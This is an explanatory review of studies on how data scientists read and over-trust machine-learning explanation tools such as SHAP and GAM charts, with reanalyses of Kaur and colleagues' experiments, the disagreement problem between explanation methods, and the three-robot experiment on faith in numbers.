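The missing ages are the easiest fault to trace from the data to the chart. Gaps are often filled with the average, and the average age was 38. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the data cover 10,000 people, of whom 2,400 are high earners. Of the 250 people who really are 38, 80 (32%) are high earners. Giving 240 high earners the age 38 adds about 230 people to this group, since a few of them were already 38. The group now has about 480 people, of whom 310 (65%) are high earners.

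After that first step, the model learns a pattern that really is in its training data, and the chart for age correctly shows a sharp peak at 38. But people's incomes don't double at 38 and fall back at 39, so anyone who sees the peak should ask where the ages came from.

One participant, who was using the GAM, noticed that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income. The participant wasn't sure why, but decided that it "makes sense". Another participant, who was using SHAP, ran a check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!", giving confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so it could confirm that the pattern was in the data without showing that the data was faulty.

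*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a better response to the same kind of clue. In a model predicting who would develop high blood pressure, some blood-pressure drugs had high SHAP values, which suggested that some patients already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. The researchers consulted clinicians, removed these patients and retrained the model. Its score on validation data fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because the removed patients had been easy to predict. A data scientist who checked only performance would have kept the faulty model because it scored higher.

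### The survey

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. They randomly assigned each person to SHAP or the GAM, and to normal or manipulated charts, which made four groups of 46 to 51 people. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most, and vice versa.

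GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. This was true of both normal and manipulated charts. These results suggest that the GAM's explanations are easier to understand, although the two tools explained different models.

Rearranging the feature names made no measurable difference to accuracy. There was little reason to expect one, because a reader can pick out the third most important feature on a ranked chart even if the ranking is wrong.

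Participants had much more trouble describing the numbers. Kaur and colleagues asked them what the score on one axis of each chart represented. This axis was labelled "Score" for the GAM and "Shap value" for SHAP.

| Description of the score axis | Single predictions | One feature (such as age) | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
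| Repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People probably knew more than the top row suggests. Somebody who wrote only "SHAP value" may have understood more but been rushing, since the survey took about 44 minutes on average. The bottom row is stronger evidence because many of these people gave a definite wrong answer. They often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. A data scientist who mistook "age: +0.5" for the model's prediction could read it as a 50% chance of repayment.

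When Kaur and colleagues asked participants how they would use the charts at work, some listed tasks that no such tool could do, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

About two thirds of participants thought the model was ready for deployment, while 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. On average, participants weren't very confident that the model was reasonable, but few mentioned any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool.

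### Why people accepted the charts

The mere presence of charts reassured some participants. One GAM user in the first study, who had never worked with a tool that visualized models before, called this one "very transparent" and trusted it more for that reason. A survey respondent thought the comprehensive display made it easy to judge the model effectively.

Others relied on the tool's reputation. A SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, but said the tool was popular and assumed the values were shown for a reason. Popularity is some evidence that the software works, because thousands of users will probably have found the worst bugs. But it is little evidence that a particular user can read the output, and no evidence that the model being explained is any good.

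Many survey respondents relied on intuition from their experience with other models. One thought the performance figures looked good and was ready to deploy the model and see if it worked. Some of those who relied on intuition would have simply asked a customer to trust their judgment.

Respondents also made up stories to explain what the charts showed. One who saw normal SHAP charts praised the model for "correctly" giving widowed people a higher chance of a high income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit, though the charts contained nothing about inheritance. Another, who saw manipulated SHAP charts, gave a similar account of a married, college-educated white person with a full-time job, and thought it made "actual sense". Kaur and colleagues had shuffled the feature names, so this respondent was justifying a ranking that no model had produced. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues examined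 this readiness to accept a plausible answer more closely in a 2024 experiment.

Two participants in the first study turned away from the tools. One complained that the GAM's charts were a visualization and not an explanation, because they came with no interpretation. The other, who used SHAP, became sceptical after failing to understand how the software calculated the values. This participant asked of the force plot, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" and wanted to recheck every earlier answer.

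Kaur and colleagues count both as cases of disuse, which seems harsh for the SHAP user. Someone who doesn't know what a number means is right to go back over the conclusions they drew from it, and most of the others didn't.

### Whether this was over-trust

The trust questionnaire gives the claim little support. The 11 participants in the first study averaged 3.70 before using the tools and 3.90 afterwards. Kaur and colleagues don't state the scale, but if it ran from 1 to 7, like their confidence ratings, both scores are just below the midpoint. With so few people, the small rise could easily be due to chance.

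The manipulated charts provide better, though mixed, evidence. People who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the presence of a chart alone didn't determine their view. But the model hadn't changed, and they were not measurably less confident that the nonsensical explanations were reasonable.

The data scientists had some excuse for doubting the model first, because they didn't know the names had been rearranged. A strange ranking from a widely used package probably comes from a strange model or strange data more often than from a bug in the package, so their reaction was sensible.

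The deployment ratings are harder to excuse. People with more doubts about a model should be less willing to deploy it, but these ratings were not measurably lower for the manipulated charts. Across all the survey's participants, rating the model's reasonableness one point lower went with a deployment rating only 0.23 points lower, so doubts apparently had little effect on willingness to deploy. The manipulated charts may still have made people slightly more cautious, since the four groups were probably too small to detect such a small difference.

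A larger gap in the evidence is that everyone in the survey saw explanations, so nobody can tell whether the charts made people more willing to deploy the model. The performance figures alone might have convinced them. The survey does show that explanations didn't stop most people from approving a model trained on faulty data.

The study also can't show whether numbers are especially impressive, because participants saw bars, curves, colours and labels as well as numerals, and no group received the same information in words. The person who decided that the peak at 38 made sense was reading a glassbox model, so the problem isn't confined to SHAP.

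The case for over-trust is strongest for people's confidence in their own reading of the charts. The 11 participants missed three quarters of the planted faults but rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 7, so they apparently read the charts less well than they thought. Their confidence may still have had some basis, because more confident people in the survey read the charts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49.

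Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call these last two correlations strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it before seeing the data. Contrary to the trend, one respondent with two months of experience worried about the peak in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no red flags in the manipulated charts.

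### Understanding and trust in later studies

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) used the same census data to study a different group of readers, 818 people who mostly knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw seven loan decisions with explanations. The model was biased because, in its training data, 31% of men but only 11% of women got loans. It approved one applicant and refused another who differed only in sex.

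In the first part of the study, 438 people used one of six kinds of chart. The two SHAP charts did well on comprehension, with the waterfall plot scoring 39.7 and the force plot 38.7, just behind LIME's 41.2 and far ahead of the weakest design's 23.0. But participants were tested on which way the decision went, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. They could answer these questions without knowing what a SHAP value is or what baseline it starts from. This may be why these novices seem to have managed better than the professionals whom Kaur and colleagues asked to define the score.

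People who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias. Comprehension no longer predicted trust once the analysis took perceived bias into account. Further experiments supported this explanation. When Kaufman and colleagues redesigned a chart to make its information explicit, comprehension and perceived bias rose and trust fell. When they made the model fairer, trust rose. So understanding helps people distrust a biased model rather than making them distrustful in general, and the more experienced people in the 2020 survey seem to have done the same.

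Kaufman and colleagues measured trust in the model, not in the explanation tool, so their study isn't a replication of the earlier one. But it casts doubt on people's ability to judge their own understanding, because perceived and actual comprehension correlated at only 0.33, even weaker than the link between confidence and accuracy in the 2020 survey.

Other readers have doubts about SHAP itself. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the EU's data-protection law, several participants found the SHAP plot confusing. One called it "too difficult for me", and two thought it might mislead people, but another said it made the model understandable. An unfamiliar chart can evidently deter people as well as persuade them. The data scientists at the technology company had more reason to trust SHAP because they knew it was popular in their field.

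### When explanation methods disagree

A data scientist who doubts a SHAP chart can run a second explanation method and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. 22 of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

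All but one of the interviewees said that values from different explanation methods aren't directly comparable. They worried about disagreement over which features come top, in what order, and with which sign. One described a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. This interviewee would trust the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The model and its prediction were the same in both cases, so how far the interviewee trusted the model depended on which method was used.

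Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to see how often they conflict. For a neural network that predicted whether criminal defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Sampling error in SHAP didn't cause this, because the model had only seven features and the researchers could include every possible group of them. The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news articles, but for images, LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

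A SHAP value and the slope of the model's output can have opposite signs and both be right, so such disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from industry, to compare pairs of explanations for the reoffending model. For each pair, the researchers chose the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Those who saw any disagreement could choose to rely on one of the methods or answer "it depends".

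When two methods disagreed and one was KernelSHAP, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose the least popular method in 7.0% of its disagreements. Some of their reasons were unrelated to the explanations on the screen. Of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP, 36% were that SHAP is better for tabular data, sometimes only because it is commonly used there, 25% were that it is more familiar, and 14% were that it is a better algorithm overall, for example because its theory is more rigorous. Across all the methods, about a third of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. Choosing on this basis is risky because an explanation that always matches intuition can't reveal that a model is doing something unexpected.

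Choosing SHAP wasn't necessarily wrong, since participants couldn't test which explanation was closer to the model's behaviour. But that is also a reason to answer "it depends", as participants did in 38% of cases. Probably the best answer came from one of them, who said the choice depends on whether you want a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour near the current input.

The paper's best-known figure is that in 86% of responses, practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring packages with good documentation, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflects the model. The sample is too small to estimate how common these habits are, but the answers resemble those of the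 SHAP users who trusted a popular tool.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists some awkward choices between conflicting explanations. But agreement is useful as evidence mainly when the methods could have disagreed, so training a model to produce agreement makes it a weaker check.

### SHAP in published research

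Researchers who use SHAP in a paper leave a written record of how they interpret it. They often include a *beeswarm plot*, which has one row per feature and one dot per person. A dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes that the plot shows importance, direction, size and the density of the data all at once. If the dots for high blood pressure are on the right, high blood pressure raises the model's prediction, but a reader can easily conclude that it raises the risk of the disease.

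*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, not just about the model. One example in the review is Park and Kim (2024), who used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. The review also quotes a 2023 paper by Berger that recommends machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard statistical method for estimating such relationships.

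The 42.5% includes claims that aren't causal, such as the claim that customers with large screens tend to be more satisfied. This describes the data and may be true even if larger screens don't make anybody happier, but it still goes beyond what SHAP calculates.

An accurate model's explanation can misrepresent the real relationships in the data, even though researchers might expect the model to have learned them. Wang and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on artificial data in which they knew the true relationships. They checked whether the explanations got the direction of each feature's effect right and ranked the features correctly. The explanations often looked good on average. They were reliable only when the model was accurate, but some were far off even when it predicted well. Of the data's properties, correlation between features harmed the explanations most.

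As a check, Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. Explanations that agreed were more likely to match the true relationships, especially in how they ranked features. Agreement between the models' predictions was much less informative. Even after this check, Wang and colleagues would use SHAP only to propose hypotheses, and other methods to test them.

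Medical papers contain similar language. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* states that a positive SHAP value means a feature "increases risk" and a negative one indicates a protective or lowering effect. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits Li and colleagues with using SHAP to reveal a dose-effect relationship between heavy metals and heart disease. Both phrases would suit an experiment on patients, but a SHAP analysis is an experiment only on a model.

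Other medical researchers are careful. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, warns that a feature's high SHAP importance isn't evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth. These few papers show that both habits exist in medicine, but not which is more common.

SHAP is not the only source of such overstatement. According to Silicon Canals, a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Isch, Dörr and colleagues classified 194,631 social-science articles that used data from a single point in time. Such data generally can't establish causes, but 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their results in the title or abstract. The rate was about 20% until 2000 and over 60% by 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), which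 reprints the paper's abstract, adds that the 1,105 participants in an experiment often took such wording as causal evidence.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 42.5% in business research, because the two reviews counted different things. But the percentages here make it less likely that SHAP created the problem. Many researchers who overstate what SHAP's ranked charts show would probably have overstated their results with any method.

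Readers who take SHAP results at face value can also be misled by an analyst who deliberately picks a model for its explanation. *X-Hacking* shows how an analyst can automatically search through many models of similar accuracy until one gives the desired SHAP result. Each model would be defensible on its own, and the published chart could correctly explain the chosen one, but readers would have no way of knowing how many others the analyst had rejected.

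## Settling for a plausible answer when a tool supplies one

The data scientist who decided that the peak at age 38 made sense had settled for a plausible answer. In a 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues tested whether explanation tools encourage this. They suspected that people stop looking for the right answer once they get a plausible one from a chart.

### Good-enough answers

Their theory comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who objected in 1955 to the idea that people compare all their options and choose the best. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, and Simon called reasoning sensibly within those limits *bounded rationality*. One form of it is *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer accepts an option that meets a standard they may not be aware of having.

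Suppose the data scientist at the bank wants to know why the model refused an applicant. She opens a waterfall plot, sees a long negative bar for missed payments, and stops there, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan. To be thorough, she would also look at the reference group, rerun the model without the missed payments, and check the data for faults, but she can't do all this for every applicant.

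*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* treats decision-making as a series of choices between gathering more information and acting on what one has. Suppose another check would take the data scientist ten minutes and catch any mistake. If there is a 5% chance that her explanation is wrong, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than 200 minutes of work (10 ÷ 0.05). If she thinks the chance is only 1%, she will skip the check unless a mistake would waste more than 1,000 minutes. So a tidy chart that makes her underestimate the chance of a mistake can lead her to stop too early, even if she sensibly weighs the time a check takes against the time it could save.

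Kaur and colleagues built their experiment around two heuristics that satisficers often use to decide what is good enough. *Anchoring* means judging by the first thing one notices, which on a waterfall plot may be the longest bar. If that bar is +0.5 for age, a reader may conclude that the applicant scored above average, even though five shorter bars of −0.2 each put the score below average. *Availability* means judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. A reader who has to work out what the model predicts for an unmarried person may think of unmarried friends with low incomes and answer "low" without adding up the bars.

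The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished quick, automatic thinking (System 1) from slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Someone who glances at the peak at 38 may explain it by thinking that people earn most in mid-career, and notice only on reflection that people aged 37 and 39 are in mid-career too.

### Five groups and five questions

Kaur and colleagues recruited 119 people with machine-learning experience, mostly through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists. They had practised it for 40 months on average. Participants worked with the same census data as in the 2020 study, including the false ages and the duplicated education feature. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

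They split the participants into five groups of 22 to 25. The control group had a model made of boosted decision trees and no explanation tool. Two groups had ready-made charts, one group's from a GAM and the other's from SHAP. The last two had interactive dashboards, which let users filter the data, compare cases and test changes. One of these groups used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with SHAP.

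Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions:

- Which feature would you remove from the model?
- Which age range is most likely to have a high income?
- What did the model predict for this person, and why?
- Why did the model get this other person wrong?
- Which change would flip this prediction from low to high income?

Each question had five options, one of each type in the table below. The examples are the options for the third question, where the model had predicted an income above $50,000.

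| Type of answer | Example | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | High income, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones | Yes |
| Plausible and accurate | High income, because this person's values are ones that raise income in the single-feature charts | Yes |
| Visually plausible | Low income, because the starting value on the chart is strongly negative | No |
| Heuristically plausible | Low income, because the person has never married | No |
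| Inaccurate | Low income, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones | No |

The visually plausible answer was meant to catch people who anchor on a prominent part of the chart, and the heuristically plausible answer those who rely on a common belief about income.

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the questions | 19.65 | 3.90 | 4.63 | 3.25 | 4.64 |
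| Reported effort (1–7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.18 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |

Every group with a tool was faster and less accurate than the control group. Kaur and colleagues summarize this as five times less time and "17% less accurate" answers. The factor of five fits the GAM charts, while SHAP users were about four times faster than the control group. The 17% is a gap of about 17 percentage points. On average, the control group got 2.96 of the five questions right (59.2%) and SHAP users got 2.12 (42.4%), a difference of less than one question, or 28% of the control group's score.

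Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools led people to satisfice, and that the answers people settled for were often wrong.

### What the control group did differently

The time gap is weak evidence for this conclusion because the control group had more to do. They had code for ranking the features, but they had to plot the effects of single features themselves from raw numbers. To explain a single prediction, they had to find a suitable package or follow a link to one. Some of their 19.65 minutes were spent producing what the other groups had from the start. Their times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.34 minutes, so a few very slow people may have raised the average.

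The control group could also see a chart explaining one person's prediction, but only if they opened the hint for the question about it. The other groups saw the chart automatically. So the experiment compares explanations that people receive automatically with explanations that they have to fetch or make.

The control group used about twice as many hints as SHAP users did, which might have raised its score. But people with the dashboards used at least as many hints as the control group and scored no better than SHAP users, so hints can't be the whole explanation.

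Less motivated people may also have given up on the control group's harder task, leaving the more diligent ones. Kaur and colleagues added hints and links to keep people from dropping out of this group. The groups ended up nearly equal in size, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that they were equally motivated.

### Satisficing or guessing

Two of the five options counted as correct, so someone who guessed every answer would score 40% on average. All four groups with tools were within five percentage points of this, and none was measurably above it. Kaur and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from the design of their questions. Their counts also make it possible to compare each group's answers with random choice:

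| | Accurate | Plausible and accurate | Plausible but wrong | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 55.2% | 4.0% | 35.2% | 5.6% |
| GAM charts | 32.5% | 11.7% | 45.8% | 10.0% |
| SHAP charts | 25.6% | 16.8% | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 24.5% | 16.4% | 44.5% | 14.5% |
| What-If Tool | 18.3% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 16.5% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

Kaur and colleagues count both middle columns as plausible. On that count, SHAP users gave 25.6% accurate, 55.2% plausible and 19.2% inaccurate answers, while random choice would give 20%, 60% and 20%. The difference is not statistically significant in a standard chi-square test (p = 0.29). Neither dashboard's users differed significantly from random choice, but users of the GAM charts did, giving only half as many inaccurate answers as random choice would.

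The SHAP group's answers are hard to explain as satisficing. Kaur and colleagues stress that satisficers don't choose at random. They pick something that looks good enough, so they should choose the plausible wrong answers more often than the control group does and mostly avoid the inaccurate one. The control group and the SHAP group each gave 125 answers. SHAP users gave 21 fewer correct answers (53 instead of 74), but only four more plausible wrong answers (48 instead of 44). They also gave 17 more inaccurate answers, which had no obvious appeal. The GAM group fits the theory better, since most of the correct answers it lost were replaced by plausible wrong ones.

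None of this proves that SHAP users guessed. A group's totals can look random even if nobody in it chose at random. Nearly everyone may have answered one question correctly and chosen the same plausible wrong answer on another. There is also some evidence that people looked at the charts. Kaur and colleagues report that most of the plausible wrong answers people chose were the visually obvious option rather than the one based on a common belief. Guessers would choose both equally often. People who had used explanation tools for more hours also chose the visually obvious wrong answer less often, though experience explained only about 9% of the variation.

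Time and reported effort can't distinguish satisficers from people who don't care about the answer, because both would finish quickly and report little effort. A breakdown of mistakes by question would help more. SHAP users probably satisficed if their mistakes cluster on one tempting option in each question, and probably guessed if their mistakes are spread evenly. Participants received a $25 gift card for completing the study, so they had little financial reason to check their answers. Paying a bonus for correct answers would be another test, because it should reduce careless guessing but have less effect on people who sincerely believe a plausible answer.

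The reported effect size also needs correcting. Kaur and colleagues describe the difference in answer types between the groups as large, with a Cramér's V of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. They appear to have calculated this using the number of participants, 119, although the underlying test counts all 595 answers. Using 595 gives about 0.21. The test also treats each person's five answers as if they came from five different people, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

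Still, the control group clearly did better than guessing, so even if SHAP users were careless rather than misled, getting finished charts may have let them be careless. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a clearer chart could help someone who misreads SHAP values but not someone who barely looks at them.

### Why interactivity did not help

Kaur and colleagues expected the dashboards to make people think more deliberately, spend longer on the questions and answer more accurately. But dashboard users spent about as little time as people with static charts and were no more accurate, even though they reported more effort and used more than twice as many hints. They also rated their tools as less usable and understood less about what the tools could do.

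Participants' comments suggest that they spent their effort on operating the interface. One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles", and an Explanation Dashboard user disliked needing so many clicks for one small change. Kaur and colleagues call this way of working "surviving". They think people with static charts took shortcuts because the task seemed easy, while dashboard users took them because the task was unpleasant. Another What-If Tool user relied on common sense about age, occupation and working hours, and said, "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses".

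Users of the What-If Tool can change a person's data and see the new prediction, but they have to think of trying this and find the control on a crowded screen. Participants averaged less than a minute per question, so many of them probably never learned to use the tool properly. The result is therefore weak evidence about simpler interactive tools, or about people who use a dashboard every day.

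The control group reported about as much effort as the dashboard users and answered more accurately. Its members were also more likely to read documentation and write code, so more of their effort may have gone into the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues conclude that tools should require some work from users, an idea related to cognitive forcing functions.

### Lower confidence and better answers

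People who were less confident in their answers tended to get more of them right (a correlation of −0.25). Accuracy was also higher among people who had less confidence in their tools, thought the data and model contained errors, or doubted that anyone should use the model in practice. The last three correlations were between 0.28 and 0.30 in size, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

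The correlations all pool the five groups. The control group was more accurate than the others, less confident, and more cautious about using the model. These differences alone could produce a negative correlation, even if confident and doubtful people within each group did equally well. Without correlations for each group, it isn't clear that doubt helped anyone who used SHAP.

In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, more confident people read the charts more accurately. This result and the 2024 one can both be right, because the survey tested whether people could read values off a chart, while the 2024 questions included tempting wrong answers. Someone who reads charts fluently has reason to feel confident, but may be less likely to ask whether the obvious reading answers the question.

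Even if the link holds within groups, the causation could go in either direction. Doubt may lead people to check the data, or they may start to doubt after checking it and finding the false ages. In the second case, making people less confident wouldn't improve their answers.

Kaur and colleagues also warn that usable tools encourage satisficing, because people who rated their setup as more usable reported less effort and used fewer hints. But people naturally report less effort and need less help when they find something easy to use. To show that usability does harm, Kaur and colleagues would need evidence that it leads to worse answers.

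### Later tests

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore the Titanic data with SHAP. Participants read a tutorial, thought aloud as they worked and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The researchers classed 12 as experts and 11 as novices, mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. All were aged 21 to 30, so even the experts were probably early in their careers.

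Novices got 80.9% of the questions right and experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than the SHAP users in 2024, who got 42.4%. The data and questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people with SHAP charts can do better than guessing. A researcher watched these participants on video, and they spent about a third of a 68-minute session exploring SHAP's output. Since everyone had SHAP, the study can't show whether they would have done better without it.

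The experts behaved more like satisficers. They typically studied one plot closely and skimmed similar ones. After some exploration, many felt they understood enough, stopped consulting the plots and relied on intuitions shaped by their first impressions. But they were also more sceptical of SHAP and often ran their own code. One expert couldn't tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, which it isn't, and so didn't feel able to base decisions on it.

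The novices read the plots carefully, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to them before answering. But they also treated SHAP's output as the truth and rarely checked it against the data. One thought the plots were more accurate than their own intuition. People can therefore over-trust SHAP even when they work hard to understand it, so settling for a plausible answer can't be the only cause. Slowing people down may not help if they spend the extra time on the same charts.

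Naqvi and colleagues first recruited through Reddit and LinkedIn, and 400 people with high scores on the knowledge test responded. Interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. For the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues had also recruited online, but without interviews, and removed only seven people for spam-like answers. Their participants probably didn't use chatbots, since the questionnaire dates from 2022, but some may have known less about machine learning than they claimed.

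Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, registered a trial that could separate some of these explanations. They planned to have up to 200 professional developers build models that predict German apartment prices. Half would get a function that produces SHAP charts, with written explanations, from a single command. Both groups would have to write code, so a difference between them couldn't arise just because only one group had to program. The models would be judged on how well they predict prices they haven't seen, so developers couldn't succeed by picking from five options. The best model in each group would win a prize, which would also give developers a reason to try.

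Within each half, some developers would see the names of the features and others would see disguised names. If explanations change developers' choices only when the names are visible, this would suggest that developers compare the charts with their existing beliefs about apartment prices. Bauer and colleagues expect such comparisons to lead developers to reject accurate models whose explanations conflict with their expectations, which is a different harm from that of satisficing. They planned to recruit through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so they too would need to check that participants are machine-learning developers.

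## Numbers taken as a sign of intelligence: the three-robot experiment

The studies of SHAP charts did not show whether the numbers themselves impress people. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *The Who in XAI*. They showed people three robots that behaved identically, one of which explained itself only in numbers. Some participants took those numbers as a sign of intelligence, even when they had no idea what the numbers meant. The researchers call this *unwarranted faith in numbers*.

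The experiment also compared people with and without training in AI. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) had reported hints from a case study that people familiar with the technical side of computing see explanations differently from others. It proposed giving the same explanation to two groups, such as the engineers and the passengers of self-driving cars.

### Three robots and two groups

Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a dome on another planet. Their food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and only robots they couldn't control could fetch it. They watched six videos in random order, showing each of the three robots succeeding and failing. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they explained what they were doing, and the researchers asked participants to pay attention to this difference.

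- The *reason-giving robot* explained in English why it was taking each step.
- The *action-stating robot* only announced the step, for example "I will move right".
- The *numerical robot* showed a row of numbers without labels.

Participants knew the robots only as A, B and C. They ranked the robots, without ties, on how understandable the explanations were, how confident participants were that each robot could do its task, how intelligent and friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. They had to write a reason for each ranking.

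One group was 96 undergraduates at an American university who were taking an AI course and had already sat exams on the type of algorithm that controlled the robots. The other group was crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. On a five-question test of programming and AI, the students averaged 4.73 and the crowdworkers 0.91. All participants were adults aged 25 or younger.

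It isn't clear how many crowdworkers took part. The preprint, *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), gives 53 and the published version gives 83, but their main results are identical. The margins of error fit 53 better. For the intelligence rankings, they are about 30% larger for the crowdworkers than for the 96 students. The difference should be about 35% with 53 crowdworkers, but only about 7% with 83. But both versions report that 46% of the crowdworkers were women, which is possible with 83 people and not with 53. Perhaps 83 people took part and the analysis covers 53 of them.

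### What the numbers meant

The numbers were *Q-values*. A robot that uses *tabular Q-learning* keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry is a Q-value, the robot's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After training, the robot looks up its current situation and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

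During training, the robot corrects the table after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the immediate reward, and *s′* the next situation, where the robot can choose among actions *a′*. The learning rate α sets how large each correction is, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

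Suppose the food is worth 100, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the table starts with zeros. The first time the robot steps from a neighbouring square to the food, the entry for that step rises to 0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50. The second time, the entry rises to 75, and with more practice it approaches 100. The entry for the step before that approaches 0.9 × 100 = 90, because the reward comes one move later.

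Suppose the trained robot is in a square where "right" has a Q-value of 90 and "up" has 72.9, so it goes right. A participant might want to know what is wrong with going up, and 72.9 is consistent with at least two answers. "Up" could be a safe detour that reaches the food on the fourth move, which gives 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9. Or it could be as short as "right" but have a 19% chance that a boulder ends the mission on the last move with no reward, which gives 0.9 × 0.81 × 100 = 72.9.

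The Q-values show that the robot prefers going right, but not whether it is avoiding a delay or a boulder. Ehsan and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't keep this information either. Each correction overwrites the previous entry, leaving only the updated estimate. Participants had even less information than this example gives, since nobody told them that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action.

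### The rankings

In the table, ">" means the group ranked one robot measurably higher than another, and "=" means the researchers found no measurable difference.

| | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | reasons > action > numbers | reasons = action > numbers |
| Confidence | reasons > action = numbers | reasons = action > numbers |
| Intelligence | reasons > numbers > action | no measurable differences |
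| Friendliness | reasons > action > numbers | reasons > action > numbers |
| Second chance | reasons > action = numbers | reasons = action > numbers |

With both groups and all five questions combined, the reason-giving robot ranked first and the numerical robot last. The exception that interested the researchers was that students considered the numerical robot more intelligent than the action-stating one (p = 0.011), even though they found it harder to understand (p = 0.002). The crowdworkers ranked the numerical robot below the action-stating one on everything except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference.

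Neither version states how many people put each robot first, but readers can estimate this from the regression tables in the preprint's appendix. The estimates don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Estimated share of first places | Reasons | Action | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, students | 55% | 16% | 32% |
| Intelligence, crowdworkers | 47% | 27% | 24% |
| Confidence, students | 53% | 22% | 24% |
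| Confidence, crowdworkers | 52% | 36% | 14% |

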